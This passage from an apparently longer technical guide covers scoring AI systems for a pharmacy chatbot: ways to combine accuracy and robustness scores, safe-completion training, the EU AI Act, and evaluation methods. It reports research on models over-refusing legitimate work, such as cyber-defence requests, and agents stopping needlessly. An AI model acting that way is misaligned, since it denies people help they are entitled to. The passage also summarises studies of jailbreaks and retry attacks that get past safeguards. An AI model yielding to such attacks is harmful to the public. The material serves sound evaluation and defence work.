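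Limits are also easier to check than weights. An auditor can test whether at most 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful without knowing the system's other scores. A weight of ten does not correspond to any particular rate of harm. With the same weight, the team might choose a system with a rate of 0.1% this year and one with a rate of 0.4% next year, because next year's models offer larger gains in accuracy.

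One objection to limits is that a system just inside the limit passes and one just outside it fails, although customers would hardly notice the difference. A system also gets no credit for being far safer than required. Limits also involve an unstated trade-off between harm and accuracy. Suppose tightening the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 means accepting 85% accuracy instead of 88%. Over 10,000 conversations, the chain avoids 5 harmful answers and loses 300 correct ones. A team that chooses the tighter limit therefore treats one harmful answer as at least as bad as the loss of 60 correct ones. Those who favour weights argue that the team should state this trade-off openly. They can add that a wrong answer about a dose may itself injure someone, which makes it hard to justify trading "accuracy" freely while refusing to trade "harm" at all.

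A limit can hide how much the other objectives lose to meet it, which is a good reason to calculate that loss but not to abandon the limit. The team can repeat its choice with slightly looser and tighter limits, compare the effects on the other objectives, and record why it accepted the loss. It can also keep a small penalty on harmful answers below the limit, so that reducing them further still counts. Because some wrong answers can cause injury, the team can classify errors by the damage they could do and count the dangerous ones under the limit on harm.

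### Five rules for combining scores

After sorting its requirements into objectives and limits, the team must still choose one system based on several scores. The five rules below use two scores between 0 and 1, accuracy *a* and robustness *r*, where *r* is 1 minus the attack success rate.

| Rule | Formula | When it is useful | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise *wa* + (1 − *w*)*r* | A gain on one score can make good a loss on the other, at a known rate | A high score can hide a very low one |
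| Product | Maximise *a* × *r* | A score of zero on either measure makes the system worthless | The ranking depends on where each scale starts |
| Best worst case (max-min) | Maximise the smaller of *a* and *r* | The weakest score matters most and the scales are comparable | Gains on the stronger score count for nothing |
| Limit on one score | Maximise *a*, subject to *r* ≥ *c* | The team can defend a particular threshold *c* | Small differences at the threshold decide the result, and perhaps no system reaches it |
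| Strict priority | Maximise *r*, then use *a* to break ties | One aim outranks the other completely | Exact ties are rare, so the second aim hardly ever counts |

When scores are multiplied, the ranking of answers can depend on where a scale starts. Suppose raters score helpfulness from 1 to 4 and give a bare refusal 1 and a full answer 4. If the refusal has a safety score of 1 and the full answer 0.2, their products are 1 and 0.8, so the refusal ranks higher. With a helpfulness scale from 0 to 3, the products are 0 and 0.6, so the full answer ranks higher. The scale should therefore assign zero to an answer with no value.

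Max-min maximises the lowest score, so it ranks a system with 0.51 on both accuracy and robustness above one with 0.50 accuracy and 0.95 robustness. That choice gives up 44 points of robustness for one point of accuracy. A robustness floor of 0.50 can be similarly wasteful, since it excludes a system with 0.90 accuracy and 0.49 robustness but allows one with 0.50 on both. Developers can also apply max-min after training, to individual answers as the model writes them.

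Giving robustness strict priority over accuracy is like using a weighted sum with a very large weight on robustness. If the team rounds scores to whole percentages, a weight on robustness more than 100 times the weight on accuracy gives the same ranking, because the smallest difference in robustness then outweighs the largest possible difference in accuracy. A system with 91% robustness and 20% accuracy would rank above one with 90% robustness and 85% accuracy, although the difference in robustness may be due to chance. To avoid this, the team can treat every system within, say, two points of the most robust one as tied and choose the most accurate of them.

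### A system that no weighted sum selects

The rules can disagree even when there are only three systems. The systems below are new, and have nothing to do with the pharmacy's candidates:

| System | Accuracy | Robustness | Equal-weight sum | Product | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

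Neither A nor C dominates B, because A is less robust and C is less accurate. B has the highest product of the two scores, and its lower score is higher than the lower score of either A or C. A robustness floor of 0.5 also selects B, because it rules out A and B is more accurate than C. Strict priority selects A if accuracy comes first and C if robustness comes first.

But B loses under every weighted sum. With a weight of *w* on accuracy and 1 − *w* on robustness, the scores are

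A: 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.7*w*

B: 0.5*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5

C: 0.2*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.7*w*.

The scores of A and C always add up to 1.1, so at least one of them scores 0.55 or more. B always scores 0.5, so it never wins, and a team cannot find a compromise by adjusting the weight. Raising *w* from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the winner from C to A, and robustness falls from 0.90 to 0.20.

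The reason is visible on a graph with accuracy on the horizontal axis and robustness on the vertical axis. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights. The winner is the last system this line touches as it slides away from the origin. The straight segment from A to C passes through (0.55, 0.55), which is above B and to its right, so B lies in a dent in the front. Whatever its slope, the line passes B while A or C is still ahead.

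Points with the same product lie on a curve that bends towards the origin, so it can fit into the dent. The curve through B, *a* × *r* = 0.25, has a robustness of about 0.28 at an accuracy of 0.90. A's robustness is only 0.20, so A lies below the curve, as does C by symmetry. For max-min, the points with the same score as B form a right angle with its corner at B. A and C lie outside it and again score lower than B. A robustness floor is a horizontal line that rules out every system below it, and the remaining system furthest to the right wins.

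Some compromises don't lie in a dent. If B's scores were (0.60, 0.60), it would be outside the segment from A to C, and equal weights would select it. The team usually can't tell which case it faces until it has measured several systems. With its actual scores, B gets half of its tasks wrong and half of the attacks on it succeed, so winning under three rules doesn't make it good enough to deploy. If the team sets a floor of 0.8 on each score, no system qualifies, and the team should look for a better one.

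### Why not choose at random?

If the chain randomly sent half of all conversations to A and the other half to C, its average accuracy would be (0.90 + 0.20)/2 = 0.55. Its average robustness would also be 0.55, so the mixture would beat B on both measures.

The average robustness is misleading, however, if attackers can retry. Suppose each attack either always works on a given system or never does. An attack that works on A but not on C then succeeds in half of all conversations. An attacker who starts five conversations has a 97% chance of reaching A at least once (1 − 0.5⁵). Since 80% of attacks work on A, the mixture resists at most about 20% of attacks if the attacker is patient, while B still resists 50% no matter how often the attacker repeats them.

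Customers would have reason to object too. Two people who ask the same question about a dose could get different systems, one that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 20% of the time, and the chain could not give either person a reason for the difference. Random assignment is easier to defend in a short trial of two systems that both meet every limit. The chain could also assign systems for a relevant reason, such as giving A to pharmacists who have logged in and have little motive to attack it.

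### Safe-completion training: a product rule in a deployed system

OpenAI used the product rule to train GPT-5. Earlier models such as o3, a reasoning model, had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example of this going wrong, in which o3 fully answered a technically worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance but refused a blunter request for the same information. Such questions are "dual-use", meaning that they can serve a legitimate or harmful purpose.

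The replacement, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the user. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to reason about OpenAI's written policy and then choose one of three responses: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, reward models score each answer for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

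*r* = *h* × *s*.

A safety score of 1 means the answer fully complies with the policy, and 0 means a severe or definite violation. Scores in between are for borderline, less serious violations. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering safer alternatives. Under OpenAI's revised policy on unlawful activity, the test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, though the model should still refuse a user who clearly states a harmful aim.

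Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant how to combine medicines on open sale to imitate a prescription-only drug. The scores in this comparison are invented:

| Answer | *h* | *s* | Product | 0.7*h* + 0.3*s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | **0.70** |
| Why the drug needs a prescription, and an offer to ask a pharmacist | 0.5 | 1.0 | **0.50** | 0.65 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

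The weighted sum ranks the harmful instructions higher, while the product ranks the safe explanation higher. The team could correct this case by lowering the weight on helpfulness below two thirds, but the threshold varies from one request to the next. Full instructions with scores of (1, 0) beat a safe answer with scores of (*h*, 1) whenever the weight on helpfulness exceeds 1/(2 − *h*), so the threshold falls to about 0.53 when the best safe answer has a helpfulness of only 0.1. With the product, an answer that scores 0 for safety never beats a safe answer that is at all helpful.

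The product is less strict about borderline answers. If the full instructions had a safety score of 0.7, their product would be 0.70, higher than that of the safe explanation, but a limit of *s* ≥ 0.9 would exclude them. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within the policy's constraints, but their formula guarantees this only when violations score 0. For milder violations, helpfulness can compensate for a loss of safety, so the result depends heavily on how the safety model assigns intermediate scores.

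### What OpenAI's comparison found

OpenAI compared two models trained much like o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. One had refusal training and the other safe-completion training, but the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the post-training data were the same. OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These two differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the new reward.

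The tests used about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, about two thirds of them on unlawful activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. Another model judged whether each answer was safe and, if so, rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also sorted the prompts by the user's apparent intent.

| User's intent | Matched experiment, effect of safe-completion training | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
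|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | Safer by 9 percentage points, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, over 1 point more helpful | Safer by 10 percentage points, more helpful |

The matched experiment gives the better evidence about the reward. Its main safety gain was on dual-use prompts, where refusal training had been weakest. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about unlawful activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is partly due to the rating scale. A bare refusal scored 1 and safety advice scored 2, so a model that had learned to add advice to its refusals was bound to score higher.

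Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the matched experiment, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the other model on these prompts and about half a point more helpful.

Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy gave similar verdicts. Three to five of them compared the answers to each of 2,000 prompts about unlawful activity. In the matched experiment, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%. They also judged 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

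OpenAI developed the method, wrote the policy, chose the prompts, designed the automatic graders and recruited the human reviewers. An independent team might have chosen harder prompts or defined safety differently. The prompts also came from ordinary use, so the results provide little evidence about robustness to an adaptive attacker, who knows the method and adjusts to it. The results do support the narrower conclusion that rewarding helpful, safe answers can reduce the drawbacks of refusal training.

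### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The law sets some requirements but doesn't always specify numerical thresholds. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). Their instructions for use must state their accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them.

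The Act divides the subject differently from the definitions used here. Its robustness rules cover errors, faults and inconsistencies, with backup systems and fail-safe plans as suggested remedies, while resistance to attackers falls under cybersecurity. Systems must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. A supplier who plants an instruction in a product page seems to count as an unauthorised third party. It is less clear whether a customer who jailbreaks an assistant they are entitled to use does too.

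In an optimisation problem, "an appropriate level" would be a minimum with no stated value. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which reads more like an objective. Article 15 contains no rule for trading accuracy against resistance to attack, so the provider must choose the levels and be able to justify them. It does require the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models.

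Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Annex I lists product laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws or a safety component of one. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives medical devices as an example of products subject to the full high-risk rules. An assistant that only checks orders and stock is probably not high-risk. The pharmacy's assistant may be high-risk if the advice it gives makes it a medical device, and the chain would then need legal advice on its classification.

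The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 and set the date for Annex I systems at 2 August 2028. The reasons it gives include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

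From 2 December 2026, the same amendment bans AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Safeguards can be adequate if they "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, so even under a ban, a developer may have to measure how often its system produces them and justify a limit on that rate.

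### Signs of a badly stated problem

Before training, the team can test its problem statement on two imaginary systems, one that refuses every request and one that complies with them all. If the refusing system comes out best, the problem statement is faulty. Adding accuracy as an objective isn't always enough to fix it, because the refusing system still wins if robustness takes strict priority. The team also needs to set a minimum accuracy or a limit on over-refusal.

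Another common fault is adding scores measured on different scales. Suppose system X has an accuracy of 90% and a helpfulness rating of 2 on a scale from 1 to 4, while Y has 87% and 4. Adding the raw numbers gives 92 for X and 91 for Y, because X's 3-point lead in accuracy outweighs Y's 2-point lead in helpfulness, even though 2 points is two-thirds of the helpfulness scale. If both scales are converted to run from 0 to 1, X scores 0.90 and 0.33, for a total of 1.23, and Y scores 0.87 and 1.00, for a total of 1.87.

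Some teams rescale each score so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. With only these two systems, X would get 1 for accuracy and 0 for helpfulness, Y would get the reverse, and the totals would tie. Adding a third candidate with 50% accuracy would leave X's accuracy score at 1 but raise Y's from 0 to about 0.93, so Y would win. A team can keep a poor candidate from affecting the choice between two better ones by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example at the worst result it could tolerate and the best it could realistically expect.

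Measuring the same thing twice gives it extra weight. Suppose system P has an accuracy of 0.90 and a harmlessness score of 0.80, while system Q has 0.80 and 0.88. P has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.84. If the team adds a second harmlessness test and both systems score the same as on the first, Q has the higher average, about 0.853 against 0.833. Ranking by the product of the scores also reverses, but the max-min ranking does not change, because repeating a score does not alter the smallest one.

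The team can look for duplicate measures by checking whether two of them rise and fall together across many systems, but it should examine the cases where they differ before dropping one. For example, harmlessness tests in English and Polish may agree on nearly every system but disagree on one that fails the pharmacy's Polish customers.

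## Measuring accuracy, robustness and ethical compliance

Once the pharmacy's team has written down its objectives and limits, it needs a way to measure each of them. It should measure them before it changes the assistant and again after every change, because training can improve a score without improving the behaviour the score is meant to measure. For example, if the team counts refusals by searching for the words "I can't help", training can lower the count by teaching the assistant to dodge questions politely, which gives customers no more help than before.

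Task accuracy is the easiest aim to measure. A panel of pharmacists can mark the assistant's answers to real customer questions that the team has kept out of training. If the assistant gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 90% on 500 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way. When two versions of a model answer the same questions, evaluators can compare them using only the questions that one answers correctly and the other doesn't. If a new version corrects 30 answers and spoils 25, accuracy rises by one point. But if each of those 55 questions were equally likely to favour either version, 30 or more would favour the new one about three times in ten, so the gain could easily be chance.

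### What the attacker knows and can do

A robustness score depends on how well the attacker knows the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A fixed list of old attacks can reveal weaknesses, but a good score on it is poor evidence that a system is robust.

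Robustness also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can inspect the model's weights and internal states, one who sees the probabilities the model gives to each possible output, and one who sees only the final text. Customers on the pharmacy's website see only the text. However, if the chain built its assistant on a model anyone can download, an attacker could practise on a private copy first. The team should therefore test with the access a determined attacker could get.

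The last part of the description is effort. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a testing toolbox that records the number of queries, the time taken and the amount of computing. It separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of running it repeatedly, because some attacks need a long search but few tries, and others need a short search but many tries. The same project found that errors in earlier testing software had made attacks look weaker than they were. Correcting these errors raised the measured attack success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same models, requests and attack methods.

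### From one try to a hundred

When attackers can retry, testers usually count a forbidden request as a success if any of the tries obtains it. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

If each try succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A tester who tried each request once would report a 1% success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but warns that it may not describe adaptive attacks or requests that differ in difficulty.

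Differences in difficulty can change the result a great deal, even if the average success rate per try stays at 1%:

| How the 1% average arises | Requests obtained within 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance per try | 63% |
| One request in ten has a 10% chance, the others none | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always succeeds, the others never | 1% |

Real systems usually lie between these cases. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They show that after a large number of tries, *N*, the share of requests that still resist is roughly

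*C* × *N*⁻ᵅ,

where *C* and α depend on the shape of the curve. A small α means that many requests are very hard to obtain, so the attacker gains little by persisting. With α = 0.4, ten times as many tries reduce the resisting share to about 0.4 of its previous size. If 40% of requests resist 100 tries, about 16% resist 1,000, so the attack success rate rises from 60% to 84%. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of less than 2 percentage points. A simpler baseline was off by about 12.

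The number of tries can also change which attack looks most dangerous. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, Feng and colleagues found that one attack method did worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth, so a defender who tested only single tries would have prepared for the wrong attack.

Tries on the same request may not be independent, because an attacker who learns from each refusal can make the tenth try better than the first. The model of Feng and colleagues does not cover this. The pharmacy can make later tries less likely to succeed by suspending an account after several suspicious messages, provided the attacker can't open new ones. The team should measure success after one, ten and a hundred tries, with the account rules switched on, instead of calculating the last two figures from the first.

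An attacker can benefit from repeating a request even without a jailbreak, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older Meta model. When it answered each request once, none of their three graders found a successful attack. When it answered each one 100 times, a grader based on the language model Qwen3-30B found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of these may be grading errors, since repetition also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one out of 100.

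### How the grader changes the ranking

People cannot read every answer in a large test, so testers use an automatic grader, often called a judge. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) show how much the choice of grader matters. They sent 250 adversarial prompts to each of seven models and graded the answers in two ways. A rule-based grader counted an answer as a successful attack unless it was shorter than 50 characters or contained a listed refusal phrase. A content grader, the language model Phi-4, classified each answer as harmful, partly harmful, refusing or confused.

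| Model | Rule-based grader | Content grader: harmful or partly harmful | Content grader: harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks like the weakest model in the first column, the second strongest in the next and the strongest in the last. Much of the discrepancy arises because the list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, so refusals with curly ones were counted as failures. This explains at least 49 of the model's 102 recorded failures. Counting those 49 as refusals lowers its failure rate from 40.8% to 21.2%.

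The content grader is more plausible, but Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated it against human labels. A preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. The grader, Phi-4, also received only the first 500 characters of each answer, and it graded its own answers as well as those of other models. The table is therefore good evidence that the ranking depends on the grader, but weak evidence about which model is safest.

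Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap. For attacks that translate a request into a less widely spoken language, the success rate was 96.0% with a grader that looked for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7% with the Qwen3 grader. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers chosen for the classifier just translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but does not help an attacker. The order of the last two graders reversed for attacks framed as fiction, where the trained classifier found no successes and the Qwen3 grader found a success rate of 37.3%.

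Part of this disagreement is about what "success" means. The Qwen3 grader used published instructions that give a refusal 0 and score any other answer by how specific (*s*) and convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5:

(*s* + *c* − 2)/8.

Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. An answer with *s* = 4 and *c* = 3 scores 0.625 and counts as a success, but a vague answer with *s* = 2 and *c* = 3 scores only 0.375. A vague answer could still do harm at the pharmacy if it encourages a dangerous combination of medicines, so the team may need a stricter definition.

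### Checking the grader against people

To validate a grader, people label a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them, which defence was active or what the grader decided. The team then compares the labels. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making models that take spoken input refuse harmful requests, reports such a check on 500 answers:

| | Grader: safe | Grader: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
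| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The grader agreed with people on 454 of the 500 answers, or 90.8%. It caught 183 of the 186 unsafe answers, a recall of 98.4%. Of the 226 answers it flagged, 183 were unsafe, a precision of 81.0%. The other 43 all began with a clear refusal, then explained the danger or suggested legitimate alternatives. Safe-completion training encourages such answers, so a team that used this grader could penalise the behaviour it wanted.

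*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends correcting the reported attack success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision. In the table above, the grader labels 45.2% of answers unsafe. Multiplying this by its precision of 0.81 gives 36.6%, close to the true 37.2%. The remaining error comes from the three unsafe answers that the grader missed.

Precision falls sharply when harmful answers are rare. Suppose the pharmacy used a grader with the same error rates on 10,000 answers, of which 100 were harmful. It would catch about 98 of those but also flag 13.7% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or about 1,356. Its precision would be under 7%, and the measured harm rate would be 14.5% when the true rate was 1%. The team therefore cannot carry over a precision figure from a test with many harmful answers. It needs people to read the flagged answers, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate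 what the grader missed.

Attacks also make graders less reliable, because they can produce garbled answers unlike those the grader has handled before. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four established graders on 6,642 human-labelled answers from several attacks on four models. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. An automatic screen for harmful content had already removed the obvious refusals, which graders classify easily, so they may be more reliable on ordinary answers. Because attacks can affect graders this much, the validation sample should come from the attacks and models being tested. Attacks that generate thousands of candidate answers also give the grader thousands of chances to make a mistake. Nasr and colleagues guarded against this by checking their attacks by hand.

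### Measuring over-refusal with harmless look-alikes

Testers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A pharmacy could pair "What can I buy to kill head lice?" with "What can I buy to kill my neighbour's dog?" A good assistant answers the first and refuses the second. An assistant that reacts to the word "kill" refuses both. The harmful question is necessary because an assistant that never refuses would pass without it.

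XSTest, the first test set devoted to over-refusal, has 250 hand-written safe prompts in ten categories. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts, with a set of 1,000 hard ones. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, note that OR-Bench found a positive correlation between safety alignment and over-refusal across 32 models. A developer who reports only refused attacks therefore omits how often the model refuses safe prompts.

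Weidener and colleagues built a stricter comparison for biology. Each of their 47 sets has three versions of the same protein-design task that differ only in the target, which ranges from a harmless human protein to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In May 2026, they gave the 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. The share of outright refusals ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Weidener and colleagues measure judgement with Youden's *J*, the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that refuses nothing also scores 0, so the refusal rate alone does not show good judgement. A model that refuses 80% of risky prompts and 5% of harmless ones scores 0.75. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a *J* 65% lower than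 that of earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky prompts.

*J* still depends on the testers' view of what a model ought to refuse. A protein that binds to a toxin might be part of an antidote, so refusing a prompt in the riskiest group is not always correct. Nine of 18 models also gave hedged, partial help on such prompts, which a simple count of refusals does not capture.

*SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether models acting on a user's behalf proceed and stop when they should. Models wrongly stopped in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and wrongly proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have stopped. The benchmark deliberately includes many cases designed to provoke needless refusals, so 28.1% is not an estimate for everyday work. Calculating a separate error rate for each type of case is still worth copying, because a system that always proceeds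 would get 52.8% of all decisions right while failing every case where it should have stopped.

### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

Purpose-built prompts may not resemble what people really ask. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI studied 2,390 real interactions from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They found a refusal rate of 12.2%, and every refusal was a mistake because every request had a legitimate purpose.

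| Task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of requests with attack-like words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of other requests. They refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they had permission, but only 11.6% from students who did not mention permission. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to remove the claims of permission, the first rate fell to 13.7%. One explanation they offer is that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them falsely. The pharmacy faces the same problem with customers who say they are nurses, which is another reason to rely on a verified login.

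The wording effect explains only a small share of the refusals. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that about one request in twenty contained the attack-like words. Those requests account for roughly 40 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals would remain even if the words were removed from every request. Campbell and colleagues also found that the words and the claims of permission together predicted refusals little better than chance, while a numerical representation of each prompt's whole meaning predicted them well.

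The 12.2% includes polite deflections and vague answers, although Campbell (2026) describes it as outright refusals in a blog post on the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*. The automatic detector also overcounted. In a check of 200 answers, it labelled 50% as refusals, while people labelled 35%. That sample evidently contained far more refusals than the full set, so scaling the 12.2% by the same ratio would not correct it. The three models in the study date from 2024, and their rates ranged from 6.6% to 19.5%, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The variation between tasks is the more lasting lesson, because an average over all requests would have hidden the 43.8%.

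### Group gaps and rare harms

Averages can hide gaps between groups in the same way. The pharmacy has set a limit of 5 points on the accuracy gap between English and other languages. If the assistant gets 90% of 500 English questions right and 85% of 100 Polish ones, the measured gap is 5 points, but its margin of error is about 7.5 points. The true gap could be anywhere from zero to more than 12 points. With 1,000 questions in each language, the margin falls to about 3 points. The team should use translations of the same questions in every language, since otherwise one group might get harder ones.

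Rare harms need even larger samples. The pharmacy allows at most 1 harmful answer in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent answers would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team therefore needs about 3,000 answers with no harmful ones before it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. If the team used a grader that wrongly flagged 13.7% of harmless answers, pharmacists would have to read about 410 false alarms. The sample should come from ordinary use, because mixing in attacks would give a rate that is accurate for neither ordinary use nor attacks.

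### Behaviour that changes over a conversation

A model can answer safely at first and become less careful as a conversation continues. *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by starting with an ordinary ethical question and adding pressure at each turn, such as a deadline or a conflict of interest. It scores each answer for toxic wording, unsafe advice, refusal and reasoning. It measures the drift between two turns as the distance between their sets of scores, then adds up the distances over the conversation.

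This total measures how much a model changes, but not whether it gets worse. If a single risk score goes from 0.1 to 0.3 and then 0.5, the total drift is 0.4. A model that goes from 0.1 to 0.3 and back to 0.1 has the same total, although it has recovered. For the pharmacy, it is more useful to compare how often the model gives a harmful answer to the same final request when it comes first and when it comes after nine turns of pressure.

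Jamshidi and colleagues also combine the average score with its variability:

*R* = mean − 0.5 × variance.

Penalising variance is sensible, because two systems with the same average can differ in how often they fail badly. (The formula needs a score for which higher is better, although the paper describes the score as a combined risk.) But the fixed weight of 0.5 is a problem. Suppose system P scores 0.80 in every conversation, while Q scores 0.95 in nine out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Q has a mean of 0.855 and a variance of about 0.081, so its *R* is 0.814 and it ranks above P, at 0.80, despite failing completely in one conversation in ten. With a weight of 1, Q's *R* falls to 0.774 and P ranks higher.

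The effect of the weight also depends on the units. On a scale from 0 to 100, Q's mean becomes 85.5 but its variance becomes about 812, because variance grows with the square of the scale. With the same weight of 0.5, Q's *R* is about −321 and P's is 80, so the ranking reverses even though neither system has changed. Jamshidi and colleagues state that their conclusions hold for a reasonable range of weights but give no figures. The pharmacy could avoid the problem by reporting the mean, the average of the worst 5% of conversations and the share that fall below a minimum score.

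The published results don't establish which models are most stable. Most of the tables contain symbols where the numbers should be, and the two that give average robustness rank the three models in opposite orders. Llama-3-8B leads GPT-4o by 0.62 to 0.46 in one and trails it by 0.54 to 0.93 in the other. A related index adds points for refusing even when a request is harmless. A model that gave the same refusal every time would also have no spread in its scores and no drift, so it would look perfectly stable on both measures, although Jamshidi and colleagues reply that these measures would reveal a model that refuses everything.

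### Hypervolume: scoring a whole set of systems

Some methods produce a set of systems that balance the objectives differently, and the team may want to compare whole sets before choosing one system. Hypervolume is the size of the region that a set dominates, measured from a reference point that is worse than every system in the set. With two objectives, the region is made of overlapping rectangles.

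The pharmacy's original candidates A, B and D have accuracies of 0.94, 0.90 and 0.78. Their robustness, or 1 minus the attack success rate, is 0.70, 0.88 and 0.97. From a reference point of zero on both measures, the area splits into three strips:

0.78 × 0.97 + (0.90 − 0.78) × 0.88 + (0.94 − 0.90) × 0.70 ≈ 0.89.

Candidate C adds nothing, because B dominates it and its rectangle lies entirely inside B's. A larger area usually means that the set offers better options, but the comparison depends on choices that have nothing to do with the systems. Suppose one training method produces A and B and another produces B and D:

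| Reference point and robustness scale | A and B | B and D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0, robustness 0 | **0.820** | **0.862** |
| Accuracy 0.75, robustness 0.50 | **0.065** | **0.060** |
| Same point, robustness as attacks needed per success | **1.00** | **1.70** |

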